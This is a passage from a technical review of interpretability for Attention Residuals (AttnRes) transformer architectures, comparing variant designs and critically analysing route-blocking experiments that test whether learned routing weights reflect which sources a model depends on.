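Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, found that four or eight slices worked best in models of 100 million to one billion parameters. Sixteen did worse than a single set of weights at every size, which agrees with the Kimi Team's result. The Kimi Team's 16 slices had 73 dimensions each, within Luo and colleagues' range of 32 to 80 for the same number of slices. The two studies therefore don't conflict, but the Kimi Team's conclusion was broader than one test with 16 slices could support.

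The gain over a single set was small, at 0.001, 0.028 and 0.006 for the three sizes, with one run for each. On a second collection of texts, a single set became worse than an ordinary transformer at one billion parameters, while the split version kept its advantage. But those runs started from random queries instead of zeros, so they are a weaker comparison. In the largest model, a slice's average weight on a source differed from the average over all slices by up to 0.28, compared with 0.067 for random queries of the same size. These differences had a correlation of 0.77 with those on separate text. So the slices learn to weight sources differently when the design allows it, even though this barely lowers the loss.

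Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, object to slicing because it breaks up a vector that should stay whole. They instead make four full-length versions of each source, compute a separate set of weights for each version, and combine the four results with learned gates. One version is the original source, and the other three also mix in the same sublayer's outputs at preceding tokens, over windows of 4, 8 and 12 tokens. At 18 billion parameters, their method reached a final training loss of 1.750, compared with 1.769 for AttnRes and 1.799 for an ordinary transformer.

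That comparison changes two things, adding routing weights and giving access to neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't by itself show that one weight per source is too few. The design is also much harder to read. To find the coefficient of one earlier output, a researcher has to multiply each version's routing weight by its mixing coefficients and its gate, then add the four products. The result varies by dimension and covers up to 12 tokens, so depth and position are no longer separate.

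The clearest evidence for a compromise comes from *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* (Wang, 2026). An attention sublayer uses its input both to decide where to attend, through queries and keys, and to supply what it copies, through values. Wang gave the values their own set of routing weights over the same sources, and trained each design from five different starting points at both 120 and 343 million parameters. The design with separate weights had a lower loss in all ten pairs, by an average of 0.030 and 0.025 respectively.

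He also checked whether extra parameters or computation could explain the gain. After half a billion training tokens, the smaller model had a loss of 3.542 with shared weights and 3.499 with separate ones. Computing two sets and averaging their mixtures gave 3.541, and fixing the value weights at equal values gave 3.539. Only separately learned weights helped much, but he ran these controls from a single starting point.

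The two sets also stayed different, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.22 at both sizes. This measure is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for ones with no overlap. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), for example, have a divergence of 0.19. In a model with shared weights, a moderate weight on a source might therefore mean that the sublayer needs it for matching but not for content, or the reverse.

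Wang is cautious about generalizing this result because the models are small, he trained them on only two billion tokens of one English collection, and the gain shrank from about 0.065 to the final figures during training. In a model the size of K3, the disadvantage of sharing might be negligible.

| Design | Sets of weights per sublayer | What each set controls | Change in loss from one set |
|---|---|---|---|
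| Block AttnRes in 16 slices | 16 | 73 dimensions | +0.006 |
| Multi-Head AttnRes, 4 or 8 slices | 4 or 8 | 128 to 160 dimensions | −0.001, −0.028, −0.006 |
| Multi-Head AttnRes, 16 slices | 16 | 32 to 80 dimensions | +0.026, +0.019, +0.066 |
| Multi-Stream AttnRes | 4 | A full vector, three of them including earlier tokens | −0.019 |
| Role-Decoupled AttnRes | 2 for attention, 1 for MLPs | Queries and keys, or values | −0.030, −0.025 |

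Losses from different studies aren't comparable, but the changes within each study suggest that using a single weight per source raises the loss, usually only slightly. The weight is still accurate, since K3 multiplies the whole vector by that one number. But a weight of 0.4 is weaker evidence that the sublayer works best with 40% of its input from that source, because training may have pushed the weight up for some parts of the sublayer and down for others.

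### What carries over from the attention dispute

In 2019, Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* disputed a similar inference about text classifiers that gave each word an attention weight. The weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also find a very different set of weights that produced nearly the same prediction. They argued that in such cases neither set of weights is the explanation.

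Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights came from a search on one text at a time, with the rest of the model held fixed, and that no trained model had produced them. They also proposed a simpler test, giving every word equal weight. If the model does equally well, its attention contributes little to its performance, and there is nothing to explain. They added that a prediction can have more than one explanation.

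AttnRes does well on their simple check, because an ordinary transformer is equivalent to AttnRes with equal weights and did clearly worse in the Kimi Team's tests. But fixed weights that ignored the text achieved more than half of the improvement, so less than half comes from the part that varies with the text, which is the part a researcher would want to read for a particular prompt.

The argument from alternative weights is weaker against AttnRes than it was against the classifiers. When a text has more words than each word's vector has dimensions, many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same result. A sublayer in K3 has at most nine sources, each with 7,168 dimensions, so only one set of weights produces a given input unless one source is an exact combination of the others. The argument still applies, but less strongly, because different inputs can have the same effect,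 for instance when the sublayer's matrices map them to the same output. If the sources were running totals, the argument would be nearly as strong as it was against the classifiers, because neighbouring totals are almost interchangeable.

The mismatch between weights and measures of importance applies fully to AttnRes, where each source depends on earlier ones, much as each word's vector in the classifiers already contained information about neighbouring words. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about several explanations is less help here, because it suits someone who wants a plausible account of an answer, not someone asking which earlier result a sublayer relied on in a given run. In Javadov's experiments, the most heavily weighted routes were not always the most important, which suggests that the caution about treating weights as importance still applies.

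### Working without a single residual vector

Some researchers think AttnRes makes interpretability harder overall, whatever the weights show. In an ordinary transformer, everything the lower sublayers pass up a token's column has to be in one vector, the residual stream at that depth, so a researcher who understood that vector completely would know everything they had passed up. With AttnRes, later sublayers can still draw on the individual sources. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of such a model as a growing cache, to which each sublayer appends its output instead of adding it to a total. After four complete blocks, K3's cache for one token contains the embedding and four block totals, or 35,840 numbers, compared with 7,168 in an ordinary transformer of the same width.

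The model still has a complete state, but that state is larger and grows with depth. It is also already divided by origin, whereas a single residual vector adds everything together. Attention over tokens involves the same trade-off, but there K3 mostly does the opposite and keeps a fixed-size state instead of separate entries. It is still unclear which form is easier to interpret, partly because researchers have spent far more time on transformers with ordinary attention and a single residual stream.

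The loss may also be smaller than it seems. A short note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, disputes the common view that the stream's linearity justifies tools such as the logit lens or steering vectors, which researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Sublayers do update the stream by addition, but the note argues that the stream isn't linear with respect to anything very useful to researchers. These tools work when the model happens to respond in a regular way, which researchers have to check by experiment in either design.

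With AttnRes, a probe can be trained on a sublayer's mixed input, on each source separately, or on all the sources together. A probe on the mixed input works as before, on one vector, and detects what that sublayer receives. But changes in its accuracy with depth have to be interpreted differently. In an ordinary transformer, information stays in the sum unless a later output cancels or obscures it. With AttnRes, a probe might fail at sublayer 20 and succeed at sublayer 21 only because sublayer 21 gives more weight to an old source. Probing each source separately shows where the information is, and probing them together shows whether it is available. A joint probe on nine of K3's sources would have 64,512 inputs, which gives it far more room to memorize its task, so control tasks become more important.

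The logit lens adapts surprisingly well at block boundaries. To decode the state after four blocks as if the model ended there, a researcher can use the final output's query to mix the embedding and the first four block totals, then apply the unembedding matrix to the mixture. Each source's score depends only on its own vector and the query, so the ratios between these five weights are the same as in the real final step. For example, if the real weights on three sources are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with 0.4 on later blocks, their weights in the lens are 0.17, 0.33 and 0.5. The normalization before the unembedding removes this difference in scale, so the result is a partial total of the same terms that direct logit attribution would list, as in an ordinary transformer. Applying the unembedding to an intermediate sublayer's input is riskier, because that mixture is weighted for that sublayer's use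 and can change abruptly between sublayers.

Patching is the method that changes most. Replacing the residual stream at one depth used to transfer everything that the sublayers below had written in that column. In K3, the equivalent is to replace every source in the column at once, including the partial sum. Replacing only one sublayer's mixed input is a much narrower test, because later sublayers still take their input from the unchanged sources.

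Replacing a single source has a side effect, because its vector also sets its weight. In the example with A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 1), suppose the patch changes B to (0, −1). Its score falls from 0.85 to −0.85, and the weights change from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.3:

| Version | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | (1.2, 0) | (0, 0.7) |
| Patched, weights recomputed | (2.8, 0) | (0, −0.3) |
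| Patched, weights frozen | (1.2, 0) | (0, −0.7) |

If the weights are recomputed after B is patched, A's contribution more than doubles, even though the researcher did not change A. Recomputing the weights measures what the model would do if B had been different. Freezing them isolates the effect of B's content, but it combines weights and sources that the model would not have produced together. If B is replaced in full, the change also passes through every later sublayer, each with its own query, so one patch can shift hundreds of weights in the same run.

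## Experiments that block the visible routes

Blocking a route avoids this side effect because it changes the weights one sublayer uses and leaves the sources unchanged. In June 2026, Javadov, at ETH Zurich, blocked routes in two small models to find out whether the routes with the largest weights are the ones a model depends on.

### Two models and a lookup task

Both models came from a public codebase, which Luo and Cai (2025) present in *Open Attention Residuals* as an implementation of the Kimi Team's design. (The post is dated March 2025, but the design appeared in March 2026, so the year is probably wrong.) Each model has 28 Transformer layers and about 0.6 billion parameters. One is a Block AttnRes model with eight blocks, which learned its routing weights during training. The other is an ordinary transformer trained on the same data. Javadov used it as a control, loading it through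 the AttnRes code so that it also produced routing weights.

Each prompt in the lookup task paired two to four names with values, such as Alice with "river" and Bob with "red", and the model had to give the value for one of the names. Its answer was whichever of four candidate values it assigned the highest probability. The wrong candidates came from the same prompt where possible.

Random guessing would score 25%, and guessing only among the candidates that had appeared in the prompt would score about 36%. Over 200 prompts, the AttnRes model scored 54% and the control 56%, so neither is good at the task.

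### Masking and renormalising

Javadov sorted the sources into four families: the *embedding*, the *current* source (the block in progress), the *previous block* (the last one completed) and the *older blocks* (all other completed ones). To block a family, he set its weights to zero and divided the others by their sum:

```
new a(i) = m(i) a(i) / (m(0) a(0) + m(1) a(1) + ...)
```

Here m(i) is 0 for a blocked source and 1 for any other. Suppose the embedding, one older block, the previous block and the current source have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Blocking the current source leaves 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. Dividing each by 0.6 gives new weights of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17.

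The division has almost no effect on the result, because it keeps the ratios between the remaining weights, and only those ratios matter.

How much a block changes the input depends on more than the weight. Let s be the blocked source, w its weight, and r the input that the sublayer gets without it. The original input was w·s + (1 − w)·r, so

```
change in input = w (r − s)
```

A heavily weighted source that resembles the rest of the mixture can therefore matter less than a lightly weighted one that differs from it. For example, if r = (3, 0), blocking a source (4, 0) with a weight of 0.6 changes the input from (3.6, 0) to (3, 0), and the two are identical after normalization. Blocking a source (0, 4) with a weight of 0.2 changes the input from (2.4, 0.8) to (3, 0), removing the second coordinate.

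Javadov could also restrict a block to attention or MLP sublayers, and to the early, middle or late third of the layers. His main measure was how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a fall of 1 makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

### A control with fixed weights

The control's routing weights follow from two settings in the code. Every query is zero, so every source gets a score of 0, and the code then adds 3 to the score of the current source. The softmax turns a score of 0 into e^0 = 1 and a score of 3 into e^3 = 20.1. With S sources,

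```
weight of the current source = 20.1 / (S − 1 + 20.1)
weight of each other source  =    1 / (S − 1 + 20.1)
```

The 28 layers form seven groups of four, and the number of sources rises from two in the first group to eight in the last:

| Number of sources | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the current source | 0.953 | 0.909 | 0.870 | 0.834 | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.742 | 0.840 |

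Javadov measured an average of 0.840 in both the attention and the MLP sublayers. The same formula gives averages of 0.042 for the embedding, 0.035 for the previous block and 0.083 for the older blocks, which also match his measurements.

A program can display a complete set of routing weights, none of which the model learned. The control's weights are the same for every text, but a heatmap of them would look like one from a model that relies heavily on recent information.

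This is a good warning for anyone who converts an ordinary model and then plots its weights. It applies less to models trained with AttnRes. Fixed weights of this kind require queries of zero, which is easy to check, and the AttnRes model's queries are non-zero in every layer. Su's measurements show that Kimi K3's queries aren't zero either.

The control's weights are also accurate in the narrower sense that the converted model multiplies its sources by them, and the family with the largest weight is the most important one. Blocking the current source reduced the log-probability by 8.24, while blocking any other family changed it by at most 0.02. The control therefore shows that a weight can be visible without being learned, but not that a large weight is a bad guide to which source matters most.

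A model fine-tuned to use AttnRes would fall between the two, and Javadov names this as a missing comparison. Luo and Cai fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models this way, and the weights collapsed onto the most recent source. When the added score was adjustable, training increased it, which brought the model closer to an ordinary residual connection. Luo and Cai observed the weights but didn't block any routes.

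### Results for the AttnRes model

In the AttnRes model, three of the four families mattered. "Cost" in these tables is the fall in the right answer's log-probability.

| Blocked source | Control: cost | Control: accuracy | Control: answers changed | AttnRes: cost | AttnRes: accuracy | AttnRes: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.0% | 0% | 0 | 54.0% | 0% |
| Embedding | 0.00 | 55.5% | 0.5% | 7.25 | 23.5% | 81.0% |
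| Current | 8.24 | 30.5% | 76.5% | 4.17 | 32.5% | 66.5% |
| Older blocks | 0.02 | 55.5% | 2.5% | 1.80 | 47.0% | 28.0% |
| Previous block | 0.00 | 56.5% | 0.5% | 0.08 | 54.5% | 9.0% |

The next table groups the AttnRes model's routes by the kind of sublayer that receives them. The third column, which isn't in Javadov's paper, shows what each family's average weight would be if all sources were weighted equally.

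| Route | Average weight | With equal weights | Cost, all layers | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding to attention | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Current to attention | 0.338 | 0.245 | 2.44 | 2.32 | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| Older blocks to attention | 0.368 | 0.335 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 1.73 |
| Previous block to attention | 0.099 | 0.174 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
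| Embedding to MLPs | 0.228 | 0.245 | 6.38 | 6.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Current to MLPs | 0.603 | 0.245 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Older blocks to MLPs | 0.083 | 0.335 | −0.19 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.20 |
| Previous block to MLPs | 0.085 | 0.174 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The mismatch between a source's weight and the effect of blocking it is largest in the MLPs. Blocking the current source, which has a weight of 0.603, makes the right answer about 3.5 times less likely, while blocking the embedding, which has a weight of 0.228, makes it about 590 times less likely. In attention, the older blocks have the largest weight, but blocking the current source has a larger effect. Javadov also points to the previous block, which has a weight of about 0.09 in both kinds of sublayer, though blocking it had no effect that he could detect.

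He describes three patterns by depth: early MLPs rely on the embedding, early sublayers of both kinds rely on the current source, and late attention relies on older blocks. The second pattern is hard to attribute to learned routing because it also appeared in the control, which never learned any routing. Nearly all the harm from blocking the control's current source came in the early third, where it was 2.71 for attention and 7.37 for MLPs. The attention figure is close to the AttnRes model's 2.32.

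Weight and effect are also mismatched in the control. Attention and MLP sublayers give the current source the same weight, but over all layers, the damage from blocking it was 2.64 in attention and 8.82 in MLPs. Some of the difference between routes must therefore come from what the receiving sublayers do, which no set of routing weights would show.

### Different tokens, layers and family sizes

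Javadov's weights and effects cover different prompts and, presumably, different tokens. He averaged the weights at the final answer token, using only prompts that the model answered correctly (108 of the 200 for the AttnRes model), but averaged the effects over all 200 prompts. He describes restricting the blocks by source, sublayer and depth but not by token, so they presumably applied at every token, including the names and values in the list. Early MLPs might depend on the embedding when they process "river" in the list but hardly use it at the final token, where he measured its weight.

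Nearly all the damage from blocking the embedding's route into MLPs came from the first nine layers, but the weight of 0.228 is an average over all 28, and Javadov doesn't give the weights by depth. If the weight were spread evenly, the average in the first nine layers would also be about 0.23. If it were all in those layers, their average would be 0.71, and anyone looking at a heatmap by depth would have picked out the right route.

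A third problem is that the families contain different numbers of sources. In the last four layers, "older blocks" covers five sources and each of the other families covers one. Equal weights would have given the older blocks an average of 0.335 in attention, so the actual 0.368 barely favors them. In attention, the current source has 1.38 times its equal-weights value, the older blocks 1.10 times, the embedding 0.79 times and the previous block 0.57 times. The damage from blocking them follows the same order, at 2.44, 1.89, 0.13 and 0.02.

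After the same adjustment, the current source has the largest weight in the MLPs and the embedding the second largest, but the embedding has the largest effect. The other two families are in the same order by both measures. Rankings of four items can easily agree by chance, and this comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it is too weak to show that adjusted weights predict effects. But it does remove one of Javadov's main examples. The clearest remaining example is the embedding's route into MLPs, for which nobody has published weights by depth.

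Family size also partly explains why older blocks appear to matter only in late layers. The first eight layers have no older blocks, so only one of the nine early layers could have shown an effect. The middle third does have older blocks, so their lack of effect there is a real finding.

Javadov compared effects only with weights, not with contributions, which are the weights multiplied by their source vectors. He doesn't report the lengths of those vectors, so readers can't rule out that ranking the routes by contribution would have been more accurate than ranking them by weight.

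### Noise, general damage and compensation

The paper gives no error estimates, even where it describes an effect as below noise. With 200 prompts, an accuracy of 54% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That is too small to cast doubt on the largest effects, since blocking the embedding changed 81% of the answers. The result for the older blocks is less certain, because blocking them changed 56 answers but reduced the number of correct ones by only 14.

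Javadov's conclusion that the route from the previous block has no detectable causal role looks too strong. Blocking that route changed 18 of the AttnRes model's 200 answers, while the number of correct answers rose from 108 to 109. The same intervention changed one answer in the control. Apart from rounding, a model gives the same answer every time to a multiple-choice prompt scored in this way, so the 18 changes are effects of the intervention. The route influences some answers but doesn't improve them on average, and a mean doesn't show this influence because positive and negative changes offset each other.

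Blocking the embedding had the largest effect, lowering accuracy to 23.5%, well below the 36% that a model could get just by recognizing which candidates had been in the prompt. The intervention seems to have damaged the model's processing of text in general, not only the lookup. The log-probability of the right answer falls whether the damage is general or limited to the lookup. Comparing it with the log-probabilities of the wrong candidates would show how much of the damage was specific to the task, much as Zhang and Nanda recommend for patching.

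Other routes may also have compensated for a blocked one, as backup heads did in GPT-2 small. Blocking the embedding's route only into attention leaves its route into MLPs open, and vice versa. The damage from blocking each route separately adds up to 6.51, but the damage from blocking both together is 7.25. For the current source, the corresponding figures are 3.70 and 4.17. These differences could arise because each kind of sublayer partly compensates for the other, though the damage could also simply compound. Javadov acknowledges that a route with no measurable effect may carry information that other routes also supply, and suggests activation patching as a stronger test.

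These results come from one AttnRes model and one synthetic task. A model trained from a different random starting point might have divided the work differently.

### What the tested sources contain

The models Javadov tested appear to use running totals as sources instead of the Kimi Team's separate block totals, which would change what several results mean.

The best evidence comes from the control, an ordinary transformer whose sublayers learned to work with the whole residual stream. When Javadov restricted every sublayer to the current source, log-probability fell by 0.015 and accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.5%. If the current source had contained only the outputs of the block in progress, this restriction would have cut off everything before that block, and the model could hardly have kept working. The current source must therefore have contained the full running total.

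The number of sources, which Javadov gives as two to eight, supports the same conclusion for both models. In the Kimi Team's design, the first attention sublayer has one source because only the embedding exists when it runs. In these models it has two, which suggests that the "current" source starts as a copy of the embedding.

Luo and Cai's description also fits sources that are running totals rather than separate outputs. Giving nearly all the weight to the latest source restores an ordinary residual connection only if that source is the whole stream. They also explain that neighbouring sources in the full version differ by only one small update, as running totals would.

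Some evidence counts against this reading. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, Luo and colleagues reproduce the Kimi Team's pseudocode, which resets the partial sum at every boundary, and say their own version also resets it. But the control can't have run that pseudocode exactly as printed. In the pseudocode, the attention sublayer at a boundary has one fewer source than the MLP that follows, so the control's average weight on the current source would differ by about 0.01 between attention and MLPs. Javadov found the two averages identical to four decimal places.

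The control's stored sources are therefore almost certainly running totals. The AttnRes model's probably are too, because it ran through the same code, though a setting in that code could make it handle the two models differently. Anyone with the models could settle this by comparing a stored source with the sum of the outputs before it.

If the AttnRes model does use running totals, the result for the previous block is unsurprising. Let e be the embedding, B the outputs of the previous block and p those of the block in progress, with weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 on the three sources. The table gives the coefficient of each part in the sublayer's input:

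| | e | B | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals (e, e + B, e + B + p) | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Same, previous block blocked | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Separate totals (e, B, p) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Same, previous block blocked | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Blocking the previous block removes B completely if the sources are separate totals, but hardly changes the input if they are running totals, because the current source still contains B. The small effect that Javadov measured could therefore be due to how this code stores its sources, and is no reason to expect a weight of 0.09 on a block in Kimi K3 to be unimportant.

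The embedding result would also need a different explanation. Blocking the embedding would only have changed its proportion in the early MLPs' input, since they would still have received it as part of the current source. The damage might come from giving the MLPs a mixture that never occurred in training.

### Whether exposure is necessary

Javadov concludes that exposing the routing is "necessary but not sufficient" for mechanistic interpretation. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported. The control exposes routing weights that it never learned, and in the AttnRes model the embedding's route into MLPs had a far larger effect than its average weight suggested.

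The first half doesn't follow from his experiments, because both models expose their routing weights and he tested none that don't. Research on ordinary transformers also contradicts it, unless inferred routes don't count as interpretation. For example, the Mary and John circuit led to a correct prediction about GPT-2 small, which has no adjustable routing weights.

A researcher can block a route even if the model doesn't expose its routing weights. In an ordinary transformer, they can subtract one earlier output from the input of one later sublayer and leave it in place for all the others, much as path patching replaces one connection. AttnRes makes this easier. Reading routing weights does, trivially, require a model that computes them.

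Javadov also claims that structured routing emerges only when routing is part of training. This is true of the control by construction, since its weights were fixed. He adds that without the intermediate cases he can't attribute the pattern specifically to training from scratch.

### The lack of other tests

Searches of the preprint literature found no replication of Javadov's study and no experiment that blocks routes in Kimi K3 or any other model trained with AttnRes. The claim that routing weights are a misleading guide to importance therefore depends on a single model with 0.6 billion parameters. There is no direct evidence for or against it in the large models that use the design.

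The closest experiments, by the Kimi Team and Wang, changed the routing during training. When Wang kept the value weights equal in a single run of his 343-million-parameter model, the loss was 3.4175, the same to four decimal places as with shared learned weights. That model adapted to equal weights during training, but a finished model that relies on learned weights might do much worse if they were made equal after training.

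Further tests could use models that have already been released. Su released all the models he trained, which have up to 4 billion parameters and use the Kimi Team's separate totals. For *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary, Full AttnRes and Block AttnRes models on the same data and released checkpoints. These models have about 400 million parameters and 16 to 32 or more layers. Running Javadov's masks on the released models would show whether the previous block still has so little effect when its outputs aren't also in the current source.

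Testing Kimi K3 would take a lot of compute, but the number of routes is manageable. Blocking each routing weight separately would take about 1,000 runs per prompt, compared with more than 17,000 to test every direct connection between its 186 sublayers.
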